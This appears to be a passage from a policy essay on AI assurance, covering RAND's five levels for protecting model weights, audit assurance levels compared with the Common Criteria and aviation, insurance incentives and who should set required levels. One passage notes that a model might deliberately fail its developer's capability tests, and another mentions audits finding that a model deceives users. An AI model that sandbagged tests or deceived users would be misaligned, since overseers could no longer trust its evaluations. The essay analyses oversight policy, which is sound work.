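### RAND's levels for protecting model weights

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave developers a second scale to aim at. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a company could plausibly stop from stealing its weights.

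| Security level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The attacker at level 5 might have up to a thousand experts, several years and a budget of $1 billion. RAND's scale is closer to the Common Criteria's attack potential than to the EALs, because it measures how strong the protection is rather than how thoroughly anyone has examined it. A company could claim level 5 and support the claim with only an AAL-1 audit, which would give customers weak evidence for it.

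RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers' plans have mostly stopped below that level. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, recommended protection up to roughly level 4, for models able to automate AI research. Anthropic's stricter security standard, first applied to a model in May 2025, excluded the most sophisticated state attackers from its scope.

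Both companies have also explained why they might not go further alone. Google DeepMind presented its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because its own precautions protect society only if other developers take similar ones. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought everyone should do, and cited RAND's view that level 5 needs government help.

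The argument is self-serving but fairly strong. If one company reaches level 5 and a rival with a similar model stays at level 2, a foreign intelligence service will steal the rival's weights. The first company has paid for protection and perhaps slowed its own researchers, but the world is hardly safer. The argument applies less well to audits, because a finding that one company's model deceives its users is valuable to those users whatever its competitors do.

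### Where the Common Criteria comparison holds

The history of the Common Criteria suggests that few developers would choose AAL-4 without outside pressure. Honeywell had a product with the highest rating, but almost nobody bought it, and AI customers have so far shown little sign of choosing a model by its assurance level. The people who would benefit most from a deeper audit are often not the customers, as with the patients in the earlier example, whose hospital bought the cheaper system.

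Competition makes the choice harder. A chief executive may believe that AAL-4 is worth a month's delay if every company accepts it, but still refuse to be the only one. Brundage and colleagues, who designed the scale, suggest starting lower, with AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AI audits also lack an equivalent of the CCRA. SecurityWeek reported that Altman told G7 leaders the world needs "globally accepted standards for testing". The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to make methods more comparable, but they didn't promise to accept each other's conclusions.

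When governments don't recognize each other's certificates, a firewall vendor's main problem is paying for repeated evaluations. A leading AI developer could pay ten governments' auditors $5 million each and spend only 0.07% of its revenue. But ten teams would then have access to all its weights, and several of those teams would answer to foreign states. The American government might well forbid that, so mutual recognition may matter more for AI than it did for firewalls.

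The main differences between AI and the products certified under the Common Criteria favour higher levels. The Common Criteria had to work for hundreds of vendors, while six companies signed the White House accord. A regulator can know six companies well, much as a few European certification bodies came to know each other's work on chips. The worst outcomes from AI are also far more serious than a stolen file, which gives governments a reason to insist on higher levels.

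A government could insist on high assurance as a buyer, as the American government did with Blacker. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public purchasing, and especially strong ones in health and defence. An AI developer would probably aim for the level the contract required and no higher, much as Common Criteria vendors did.

Insurers could also set a level, if they cover the risk. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $10 billion for harm caused by a company's models and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. Its expected cost is $100 million a year. If it lowers its estimate of that chance to 0.8% after an AAL-3 audit, the expected cost falls by $20 million, four times the assumed fee. The company would have a financial reason to accept the audit without any new law on audits.

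That reasoning holds for large accidents but not for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so neither it nor its insurer would take the other $9 trillion into account. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle quickly whether insurers can exclude AI from ordinary policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

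### Who should set the level

Leaving the choice to the developer has some advantages, because the developer knows its system best and can try an unproven kind of audit without waiting for a regulator. METR received its access in 2026 this way, and a rule written two years earlier would probably have required less. But a developer that makes the choice will weigh its own costs more heavily than the risk to other people, and experience with the Common Criteria suggests that most would stop below the top level.

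In aviation, the worst effect of a failure determines the required level, so an engine controller has to meet level A whatever its maker prefers. A similar rule for AI would set the level by the worst a system could do. A model that only summarises documents on an isolated computer might need AAL-1, while the same model running experiments with internet access might need AAL-3. This would give developers an incentive to remove dangerous permissions, since doing so would spare them the deeper audit. The rule would have to cover systems used only inside the company, since those can cause harm too.

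It is hard to judge how severe the worst case could be. Boeing got this wrong for the 737 MAX, even though aviation had decades of accident records. AI companies' estimates depend heavily on their own tests, which a model might deliberately fail. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold show how far an informed outsider's view can differ from the developer's, even when both have private data. The developer shouldn't assign the severity rating if that rating determines the cost of the audit.

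It isn't clear who should. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. That board could in principle take on the job. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would supervise the auditors, with standards that need the government's final approval.

### A level that nobody can reach

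The strongest practical objection to fixing the level by severity is that the required level may not be achievable yet. Suppose a law required AAL-4 for any model able to help build a biological weapon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues hoped for the necessary techniques by late 2027 at the earliest. Until then, no company could comply. If the government enforced the law, it would ban such models without having debated a ban. If it granted waivers, the law would have no practical effect, as happened with the A1 requirement in many of the contracts that originally included it.

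Some people would accept the ban. They could argue that nobody should run a model if nobody can show that it won't cause a catastrophe. Airlines already can't fly passengers on an aircraft whose engine software has failed level A, the strictest aviation level, and few would call that unfair to the manufacturer. But manufacturers could already meet level A when regulators demanded it, and a country can keep unapproved aircraft out of its airspace. A ban on a model in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to build it, and wouldn't recall weights that are already public.

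A government could instead require the highest level that auditors can deliver, and limit what the system may do until a higher one is available. Today that might mean AAL-2, with restrictions on internet access or unsupervised research. The government could also announce a date for AAL-3, so companies would know what to prepare for. Makers of separation kernels lacked that kind of certainty, which chip makers have had.

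The date would be credible only if somebody had developed the methods by then. A developer that would rather stay at AAL-2 has little reason to pay for research that makes AAL-3 possible, and could later cite the lack of methods as grounds for another extension. Brundage and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to share the cost of that research with the companies, and the most advanced companies to take part in early trials. Each trial would cost a few million dollars, so a government could pay for the first ones itself and keep control of the timetable.
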